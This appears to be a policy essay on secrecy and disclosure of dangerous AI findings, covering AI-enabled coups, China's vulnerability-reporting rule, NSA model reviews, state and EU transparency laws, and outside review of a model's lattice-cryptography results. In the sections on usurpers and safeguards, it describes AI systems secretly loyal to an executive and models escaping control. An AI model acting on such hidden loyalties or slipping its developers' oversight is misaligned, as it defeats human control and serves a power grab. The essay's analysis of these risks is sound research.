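Secret rules would make it easier for officials to punish their critics. If two companies had equally capable models, officials could block the one whose owner had criticised the president and tell him that his model had failed a security review. He couldn't show that they had treated him unfairly, because he would have seen neither the standard nor his rival's result. Anthropic won a retaliation case in August 2026, but the defence secretary had announced the measures against it in public. A company that was refused privately would have much less evidence to show a judge.

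Secrecy can also protect people who have made a mistake. An agency that rejects a safe model or approves a dangerous one avoids blame if nobody learns of the decision. Companies are similarly tempted not to keep logs of who used a model and for what, because a court could demand them. Davidson and colleagues want companies to keep these logs, but admit that the legal risk gives them a reason not to.

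### Two kinds of usurper

A head of state would start with legal authority and soldiers but would need the technology. Davidson and colleagues describe one scenario in which a president cites national security to put all advanced AI development under a new agency. He then uses its best models to plan campaigns, watch the population and choose which opponents to prosecute, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

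A company leader attempting a coup would have the technology but no army. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive whose company automates its own research, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, he orders the robots to make weapons. He could also use AI systems that the army had already bought and that were secretly loyal to him. If the government took the technology away from him to prevent this, it would create the conditions for the president's coup.

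### How much of this is speculative?

Davidson and colleagues say that all the main risks they describe require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. They assume models that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. AI has come closest to this level in breaking into computers, since OpenAI's Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. An army that machines design and build without human workers is much more speculative.

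They also assume that AI uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does when they estimate the size of an AI workforce. They cite a forecast that the largest company could perform about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030, and estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Dividing the first figure by the others gives between one million and ten billion artificial workers.

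They also need one group to get far ahead of the rest. AI has never taken over AI research, but one researcher, Davidson, forecasts a 40 per cent chance that if it did, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates in the first four months. That would be nine times the normal pace, so a 90-day lead over a rival that had not yet automated its research would be worth about 27 months of ordinary progress.

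For now, competition makes exclusive access difficult. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped university researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. This shows that useful abilities of this kind are not confined to a few American companies, though not that Chinese models match the best American ones.

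Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A usurper therefore may not need to control a whole army. But coups have been rare in mature democracies, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one.

Democratic backsliding requires fewer of these assumptions. Elected leaders weakened the checks on their power in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland without advanced AI, and a government with better tools for surveillance, propaganda and finding legal loopholes could do the same faster. Backsliding is the more likely danger in the near future, and unpublished rules would contribute to it even without secretly loyal robots.

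### China's 48-hour rule

A Chinese regulation requires companies that do business in the country to report flaws in their software to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. This gives the government early access to a kind of dangerous knowledge. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists the regulation as in force since 1 September 2021.

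In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the reports go. The ministry has to share them with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team, which runs a database whose partners can see the reports. These partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hacking of an American health insurer; and a research centre at a university that has supported military hacking.

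The regulation also stops independent researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists, unless they coordinate with the manufacturer and the ministry. A manufacturer that learns of a flaw from researchers must report it to the ministry within two days. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool.

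Some evidence suggests that manufacturers were receiving fewer reports of flaws in their products. The emergency team published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the ministry had been passing reports to the manufacturers, the flaws would have appeared in the database once repairs were ready. At least one foreign company told them that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry while receiving far fewer reports from China than before.

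The Ministry of State Security also runs its own database of software flaws. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Cary and Del Rosso report that the ministry then removed the historical data from its website. This is a small but clear example of an agency using control over information to hide what it had done.

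China's foreign ministry defended the regulation to Insurance Journal (2025), saying it aims to prevent leaks and supports giving information directly to manufacturers, including foreign ones. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system probably helps some Chinese companies detect attacks and fix their software. But they note that American companies typically fixed flaws within about nine days, which leaves little time for a central database to help defenders.

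Collecting flaws also doesn't guarantee that anyone repairs them. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an essay by the journalist Chang Che, describes how American researchers used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind most websites. A week after the flaw was disclosed, the United States had repaired more than a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4 per cent. Che blames a system that is better at hoarding flaws than at fixing them. One case is weak evidence for this, because companies may be slow to install repairs for many other reasons.

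Cary and Del Rosso show that spies can access the reports of flaws that companies must file, but they do not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft saw Chinese hackers use more previously unknown flaws after the reporting requirement took effect and thought the requirement was the likely cause, though it had less than a year of data.

The Chinese case is even weaker evidence about democracies. China was an authoritarian state long before 2021, so the regulation can't show that a first look makes a country authoritarian. A democracy could also require the agency to pass each flaw to its manufacturer by a fixed date, and courts and newspapers could expose an agency that didn't. But the Chinese ministry doesn't have to break any rule for reports to reach an intelligence service, because the regulation requires it to share them, and the same could happen in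 a democracy. If the NSA obtained the first look it was reportedly considering, the public would need to know who else could see the findings, and for how long.

### The NSA's private review of models

The United States reviews AI models under rules the public can't read, though it has no equivalent of China's regulation. On 6 December 2026, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know and sometimes delays them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that it was not entirely clear why it kept this quiet. He likened this arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

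He nevertheless approved of what he had learned, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". There are good reasons for this view. Without government review, companies would police themselves, and the NSA has the expertise to test the best models properly. A review that stops a dangerous release does more good than an unenforceable published rule. Officials also have good reason to keep the details of a failed test private.

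But VandeHei doesn't say which models the government rejected or what was wrong with them, so his readers can't tell whether the decisions were smart. The standard is also secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the government's framework a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

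The secrecy favors large companies that know the rules, because they can design their next models to pass while small companies have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the rules, that the government largely left out open-source developers, and that groups on the left and the right wanted the rules published.

The companies that know most about the review also have reasons not to complain about it. In August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that technology companies were proposing safety measures to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

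None of this makes the United States an authoritarian state, and the officials involved may be acting entirely in good faith, but a later administration would inherit the same system. Because the reviews already happen in private, outsiders would see no change if that administration used them to punish a critic or protect a friendly company. Publishing the standard and the number of refusals would make such abuse easier to detect without revealing how to misuse any model.

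### Openness can arm tyrants too

Not everything should be public, because openness can also help dictatorships. A dictatorship that downloads a model's weights can adapt the model to censor messages or search recordings of its citizens, and the developer can't take the weights back. The regime doesn't need a secret model or a technological lead, because it already has police and prisons. Publishing a software flaw can also help the regime by letting its police break into dissidents' phones before anyone installs a fix.

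In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that terrorists could use advanced AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They want governments to treat the most capable systems somewhat like nuclear material, tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights against theft. A free society that suffered such an attack might accept emergency powers it would otherwise reject, so too much openness could indirectly lead to authoritarian rule.

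A government that controls the chips and the weights has much of what the president in Davidson and colleagues' scenario needs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely partly on other countries to restrain such a government. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country dominance, and think this threat would deter such projects. This might restrain a government abroad, but it does little to protect its own citizens. Deterrence also requires rivals to know roughly what a project is doing, so even this security-focused strategy can't work if everything is secret.

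Both works warn against a crash programme for superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that it would provoke rivals, while Davidson and colleagues fear that whoever ran it could seize power. Davidson and colleagues still see advantages in a single project, including better protection against theft, and accept it if nothing else would reduce other serious risks.

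### Safeguards against both dangers

The choice is easier if there are options between one person having access and everyone having it. Davidson and colleagues recommend different arrangements for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have access or oversight | Danger of sharing too widely | Danger of sharing too narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Several government bodies | Terrorists and hostile states could build them | One person could arm a private force |
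| Breaking into computers | At first, people who protect critical systems, with several parties monitoring them | Criminals could attack before repairs are ready | A lone user could exploit flaws instead of fixing them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Rivals could catch up | Nobody else could detect a hidden loyalty |
| Political and business strategy | The public where possible, otherwise staff, auditors, all parties and foreign governments | Some users could manipulate others | One leader could outmanoeuvre everyone else |

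Security measures that stop a foreign spy can often stop an ambitious executive too. If a company requires two people to approve any access to an unrestricted model, a thief who has stolen one employee's password can't get in, and neither can the chief executive acting alone. Davidson and colleagues stress that these controls have to bind senior executives, because they are best placed to demand an exception.

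Another measure uses a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The developer could give the fingerprint to an auditor and a legislature, who could later check that nobody had tampered with the model but couldn't learn from the code how to build one. But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody trained into the model before the fingerprint was made. To look for that, auditors need access to the training data, which they can inspect inside the company without publishing it.

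Developers can also say what their internal models can do without explaining how. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Davidson and colleagues would publish as much as is safe and show the rest to employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from all the major parties. They would also protect whistleblowers by law in case those channels fail. Even a short public statement about an ability gives rivals a hint, as happened with the encryption weaknesses, but disclosure is usually still worth it when the ability could help someone take over a country.

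Governments can reduce the risk from hidden loyalties by buying military AI from several independent developers, so that one compromised supplier doesn't control every system. But more companies then hold dangerous knowledge, which gives thieves more targets and makes an unwise release more likely.

A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, cannot be changed without the other party's agreement, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Contract terms offer less protection than the first reply suggests, because a government can find another supplier. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Only a law could impose the same limits on every supplier.

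## Can the public set rules for secrets it cannot see?

Legislators can't see most of the secrets that a law covering all developers will apply to, and neither can the voters who elected them. Thompson argued that citizens can openly decide which kinds of secrets to allow without learning the secrets. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, has proposed a similar division of labour for research.

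### Kitcher's well-ordered science

Kitcher set out his ideal of "well-ordered science" in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. *Science and the Common Good*, a review, defines it as science whose research agenda and applications are under public control, guided by democratic deliberation. Kitcher thought that simply letting majorities vote on research could produce "a tyranny of the ignorant". According to American Scientist, he proposed instead that groups representing every part of society learn from scientists before deciding.

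According to a review of Kitcher's 2011 book *Science in a Democratic Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people should defer to experts on scientific questions but that nobody is an expert on value judgements. If this were applied to secrecy, specialists would estimate how soon a rival will find the same flaw, and the public would decide how much risk to foreign hospitals to accept in return for more time to repair its own hospitals.

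Kitcher also denies that scientists have an absolute right to investigate anything they like, as Carnegie Council's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* explains. His main example is research meant to show that a disadvantaged group is naturally inferior. Such research can make the group's position worse and discourage its members from pursuing their own inquiries, so he thinks society has legitimate reasons to limit it. But Carnegie Council notes that he does not call for a legal ban, because a ban would make people suspect that the authorities were hiding an uncomfortable truth.

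His reason for limits also applies to an attack on a cipher, since the people it would harm have a claim to be considered too. His reason against a ban applies less well, because a government that withholds a cipher attack really is hiding a truth. It can reduce suspicion by admitting this and explaining when the secrecy will end.

Kitcher's standard is what people would choose if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *Kitcher on well-ordered science* argues that neither Kitcher's arguments nor the traditional ones for democracy justify this standard. The standard also shares a weakness of Kant's test, because an official can apply it alone and decide in his own favour, whereas he would find it harder to invent the result of an actual vote on a rule.

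*Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* adds that the ideal takes too little account of how commercialized research has become. The public can influence university science through the grants it pays for, but AI companies fund most of their own research, so the public needs a law to influence what they do.

### Ignorance, delay and vagueness

The American Scientist reviewer, who had tried all his life to explain science to non-scientists, doubted that Kitcher's groups would learn enough. He thought the plan would seem reasonable only to people who had never tried to do the same. Cryptography is hardly easier to explain than genetics. But people need much less knowledge to set a general rule than to judge a particular case. They don't need to understand the mathematics of an attack to decide whether a company should warn hospitals before it warns its investors.

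Members of a citizens' panel would still depend on whoever taught them. When the encryption weaknesses became public in December 2026, the people who knew the details had reportedly promised not to discuss them. Independent cryptographers could have taught a panel how long ciphers take to replace, but not how serious these weaknesses were. The panel would have known enough to write a rule in advance, but not enough to judge whether this case deserved an exception.

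Legislatures are also slow. California's main law on frontier models took almost nine months from introduction to enactment in 2025. New York's legislature passed its version in June 2025, but it takes effect only in January 2027. A rival 90 days behind could have caught up long before then. This is a serious objection to asking a legislature about each finding, but a rule already in force applies on the day a company makes the discovery.

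A rule written in advance can still be too vague to settle many cases, like the vote to withhold "harmful information". Even if the legislature can't define "harmful", it can reduce this problem by specifying other things, such as who has to prove the danger, whom the holder must tell, and when the secrecy ends (for example, after one year).

### What California makes developers publish

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Its approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called for policy based on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise. In return, the companies must disclose evidence, which government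 bodies can check.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of using models internally. A company can rewrite its framework, but it must publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

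When one of these developers releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

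This definition leaves out most of what a model discovers. If a model found an attack on a bank's cipher that human criminals could use, the danger would not count, because the criminals would be in charge of the attack. A company also doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months. Unreleased models found the encryption weaknesses of 2026, so SB 53 would probably not have made the companies reveal even that they had found something.

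Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The public can't request these reports, but from January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without names. The definition of an incident is narrow. Amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A stolen model counts only if the theft leads to death or injury. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake.

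### Redactions that nobody has to check

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing the information itself, and keep the full version for five years.

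Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent, then removes the test questions and writes, "We have removed 40 questions because they identify steps that are hard to find elsewhere." That notice would make the questions a shallow secret instead of a deep one. But the statute sets no date for publishing them, even after the five years end.

It also doesn't require anyone to check the redactions. Hattingh (2025) raised this objection in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, while California and three other states were still considering their bills. Almost any commercially valuable information can be a trade secret if a company guards it, including the fact that it is working on a particular ability. If a company had a cheap new safety test that rivals could copy from the basic idea alone, it could lawfully hide the whole test, and the public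 couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the whole law on similar grounds. The law holds companies to their own commitments, but enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and an attorney general who becomes suspicious. California has since passed laws on independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

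Hattingh proposes barring companies from using trade secrecy to hide information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, although they could still hide it to protect public safety. Companies would also have to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge a redaction after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials challenge trade secrecy claims, and let members of the public ask them to.

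He thinks states should act early because American law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data the company submitted later without that promise. If AI laws protect every trade secret for years, companies may be able to argue that they invested on that understanding, and the state could then have to compensate them if it passed a stricter law.

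### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's SB 53 because lawmakers largely rewrote it before it took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same redaction clause as SB 53. According to Hattingh, the original bill would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted documents, but the new clause doesn't mention this power.

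New York is stricter in other respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any change to the three-month schedule for reports on internal use. In California, the company can set a different reasonable schedule itself. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but members of the public can't sue under the act. Illinois has also passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

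The European Union gives its regulator more information than it gives the public. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop the largest general-purpose models, and they can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's AI Office can ask for detailed descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards. The public gets summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the measure on publication does not require them to explain what they removed.

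artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives the act's confidentiality rule. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion makes theft less damaging, but it can also leave the company with the only copy if someone later wants to know what officials saw. The code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to keep their main documentation for ten years.

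| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where necessary to deal with serious risks |
| Developers must explain redactions | Yes, as far as the secret allows | Yes, as far as the secret allows | Not under the code's publication measure |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
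| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force |

The EU postponed some parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but the National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce them since 2 August, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

### Could Washington override the states?

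By the end of November 2026, the federal government had tried to weaken the state laws but had not overridden them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that state laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

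Pressure may weaken a state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. The legislature may have had other reasons, since the original law was controversial from the start.

A bill in Congress would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act more directly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand. It is not obvious which secrecy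 rules are more protective, because a state that required developers to publish more test results would help users judge a model but might also help attackers.

### What people say when asked

Much of the evidence on public attitudes concerns AI in general. *Democracy in the Dark* (Kwon, 2025) argues that transparency has support across American politics, but it relies on quotations from politicians, who may not speak for their voters.

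In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,000 adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

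The two results are consistent if people want rules but don't trust officials with wide discretion. None of the survey questions was about secrecy, though. Someone who distrusts both companies and government might want a strict rule on secrets or no secrets at all. The surveys also came before the disputes of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

The Collective Constitutional AI experiment tested whether ordinary people could write rules for an AI system. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's,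 and showed less social bias. People without technical training had produced rules that engineers could use. But Anthropic chose the topic, combined similar statements and remained free to ignore the result. The rules also covered only how the chatbot should behave, not what its maker could keep secret.

In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each took up a question closer to secrecy. After hearing from experts, they considered whether they would accept a more accurate AI system that could not explain its decisions. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but they did distinguish between the cases. In 2024, a Belgian panel of 60 randomly chosen people spent several weekends discussing Europe's approach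 to AI. Neither exercise dealt with withholding dangerous findings. A future panel could consider how long a company may hide a flaw and who should be able to extend that time.

### A short rule for dangerous findings

The gaps in the American and European laws suggest what a rule on findings would need. A legislature might start with this one:

1. A company or public body may withhold the details of a finding only if they would help someone attack a system in use or make a weapon that could kill many people. Embarrassment, profit and usefulness for spying are not valid reasons.
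2. Within seven days, the holder must tell whoever can repair the system and give an independent reviewer written reasons for secrecy. If the reasons do not show that publication would do more harm, the holder must publish.
3. Within 30 days, the holder must announce that it is withholding a finding, what general kind it is, and when the secrecy will end.
4. The secrecy ends 90 days after a repair becomes available or one year after the discovery, whichever comes first. The reviewer may extend it by up to six months at a time and must announce each extension.
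5. Anyone who knows the secret, including an employee, may ask for a new decision from people who took no part in the first. They must decide within 30 days.

Suppose a company's model discovers on 1 March that an electricity meter used in four million homes obeys forged commands to cut off the power. The company tells the manufacturer and the reviewer by 8 March, and at the end of the month it announces that it is withholding one flaw in "household equipment". If an intelligence service asks it to delay warning the manufacturer because a hostile country uses the same meters, the company must refuse under the rule, because usefulness for spying isn't a valid reason and the manufacturer must be told within seven days.

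In April, an engineer at the company appeals because she thinks people who use dialysis machines at home should know now that their power could fail. The rule gives her the right to a new decision but doesn't determine what it should be. A warning would let patients arrange a backup supply, but it would also tell attackers which equipment to examine. The reviewers might privately warn hospitals, which could help their patients prepare without naming the meter.

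The manufacturer has a repair ready on 1 November, so the secrecy is due to end on 30 January. By then, 1.2 million homes still have the old software, and the manufacturer asks for six more months. Herr and colleagues measured a yearly rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent, which implies about a 7 per cent chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time. The chance could be much higher with several AI companies searching. The reviewer has to weigh that risk against the harm of telling every attacker at once, and consider whether publication would push the electricity companies to finish the repairs.

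| Question | What the rule settles | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May the company hide the method? | Yes, if publication would do more harm | How much harm is likely |
| May it hide that there is a secret? | Only for 30 days | How vague the announcement should be |
| May the intelligence service delay the warning? | No | Nothing |
| Should patients hear early? | Someone can appeal on their behalf | Whether a warning helps them more than attackers |
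| When does the secrecy end? | 30 January, without an extension | Whether slow repairs justify six more months |

A legislature could make different choices. It might allow spying as a reason for secrecy, as the American process for software flaws does, but voters would then know that it had. It might allow three years for equipment that is hard to replace. Kitcher thought nobody was an expert on value judgements like these, and legislators can make them without having heard of this flaw.

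The rule permits secrecy but doesn't require it, so a reckless company that found the same flaw could publish it on the first day. A US law forbidding that would have to survive the courts' strict test for prior restraints.

It would also work badly for a broken cipher. Messages recorded before the switch to a new cipher stay vulnerable afterward, so the reviewer might have to extend the secrecy every six months for a decade. A legislature that wanted to protect those messages would do better to write a separate rule for ciphers, with a longer limit and regular reports on how many of the messages were still worth protecting.

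## Who can check a secret decision from outside?

A rule like this leaves its hardest questions to an independent reviewer. Somebody has to appoint that reviewer and decide what they may see and whether they can overrule the company or ministry that wants the secret. Governments have tried several arrangements for their own secrets, and AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine theirs. Sagar's worry applies to all of these arrangements, because the public can't watch a review that happens in secret. But outsiders can find out whether the reviewer depends on the company or government under review for access, pay or a security clearance, and sometimes they learn years later how well the review went.

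### Committees of the legislature

After inquiries into assassination plots and domestic spying, the US Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Party leaders choose the members. By law, the executive must keep both committees "fully and currently informed", but a president can tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert actions. The committees can demand documents and press for budget cuts. They can't lift an agency's secrecy on their own, though a Senate rule lets the full Senate publish information over the president's objection.

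For years, the Senate Intelligence Committee knew too little to oversee the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. The agency began using methods such as waterboarding in 2002 but did not brief the full committee until September 2006, hours before President Bush announced the programme. When the committee's staff later investigated, they worked in a CIA building on computers the agency had supplied. CIA employees searched the staff's part of the network, and the agency's director apologised for this in 2014. That December, after a long argument with the CIA and the White House over what to delete, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The full report of more than 6,000 pages stayed secret.

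The committee eventually exposed serious abuse, which a body without its own budget and legal powers might never have done. But it was four years late, and it relied on the agency to tell it there was something to investigate.

### Judges who read evidence in private

A judge can read a secret document in private and order its release, which makes courts stronger than most other reviewers. American judges have had this power in freedom of information cases since 1974. But judges don't always read the documents. After a military aircraft crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it might reveal secret equipment. In 1953, the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. One victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance, and the families argued that it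 had never contained a military secret.

The US surveillance court's main job is to review secret requests, though Snowden's disclosures damaged its reputation. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from federal judges with life tenure, so the agencies can't threaten their pay or careers. The judges can reject a request, but they usually hear only the government's side. From 2006 they approved orders for the phone records of most Americans. In 2009, one of them found that the NSA had been breaking the court's limits on searching those records for almost three years and had described its practices inaccurately. In 2015, a federal appeals court that heard both sides ruled that the statute used to justify the collection had never authorised it.

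In 2015 Congress tried to provide the opposing side that the court's hearings lacked. It told the court to name at least five outside advocates eligible for a security clearance, and to appoint one in any case that raised a new or significant legal question, unless the judge thought this inappropriate. The judge decided which secret material was relevant to the advocate's work, and the advocate could not appeal on their own.

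An advocate can more easily challenge the government's reading of a law than spot a missing fact. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four, and an advocate who read the same files might not have noticed what was missing. A closed hearing on whether to keep an AI model suspended would have less of this problem, because the developer could contest the facts. But if the developer and the government both wanted secrecy, someone else would have to argue for the users.

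### Twenty-one cryptographers

Expert boards can understand technical evidence that most legislators and judges can't. The American biosecurity board had experts with clearances, but it could only advise. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which became public in November 2026, doesn't even have government backing. It grew out of an initiative by Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of EPFL, a Swiss university, to coordinate AI companies, NIST and academics, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), a summary of an interview with an Ethereum Foundation researcher.

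CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Fourteen work at American universities, including Dan Boneh at Stanford, Matthew Green at Johns Hopkins and Nadia Heninger at the University of California, San Diego. The others come from universities and research institutes in Europe and Singapore and from industry. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had not said how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

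On 16 November, Anthropic gave several members a collection of results about lattices that an unreleased model had produced. Basis Desk counted roughly 26 results. The most important was a quantum attack, which Anthropic published two weeks later. It targets the kind of lattice used in two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers. It concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than previously known attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be much too few to break the smallest version of either standard.

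The attack matters because of how its running time grows with *n*, the size of each structured part of a lattice. When the number of parts is fixed, CIRG gives the running time as *n*^O(log *n*). As a simplified comparison, suppose that an attack used to take 2^*n* steps and now takes *n*^(log₂ *n*). Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the old number of steps by 2²⁵⁶ but the new number by only 2¹⁷, so making the parts larger adds far less security than designers thought. The two standards keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding parts. The simplified formula would give 2⁶⁴ steps, which might be feasible one day, but the real formula contains other large factors that push the number beyond 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

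CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon but advised organisations to keep switching to post-quantum methods, preferably combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Without that information, a reviewer sees only a company's successes and can't tell whether a cipher withstood a serious attempt to break it.

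The members don't work for Anthropic, but some had a stake in the outcome. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both standards, which made him well qualified to judge an attack on them but gave him a reason to hope it would fail. CIRG used AI models to estimate the resources the attack would need, and its statement doesn't name the models. Neither problem is serious here, because Anthropic published the results and any cryptographer can check the verdict.

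### How the review group fed the rumours

Anthropic had planned to publish on 25 November, then postponed to 27 November and finally to 30 November. Justin Drake said in an interview that word had leaked in the meantime because too many people were involved and they talked on Slack instead of an encrypted service such as Signal. By 28 November, newspapers were reporting rumours of a breakthrough.

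The next day Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's website, which listed the members and a "forthcoming" statement. Kanchwala reports in *'Not An Anthropic Group'* that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and that some readers took it as a sign that Anthropic was about to announce a major discovery. Weis replied that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to announce anything.

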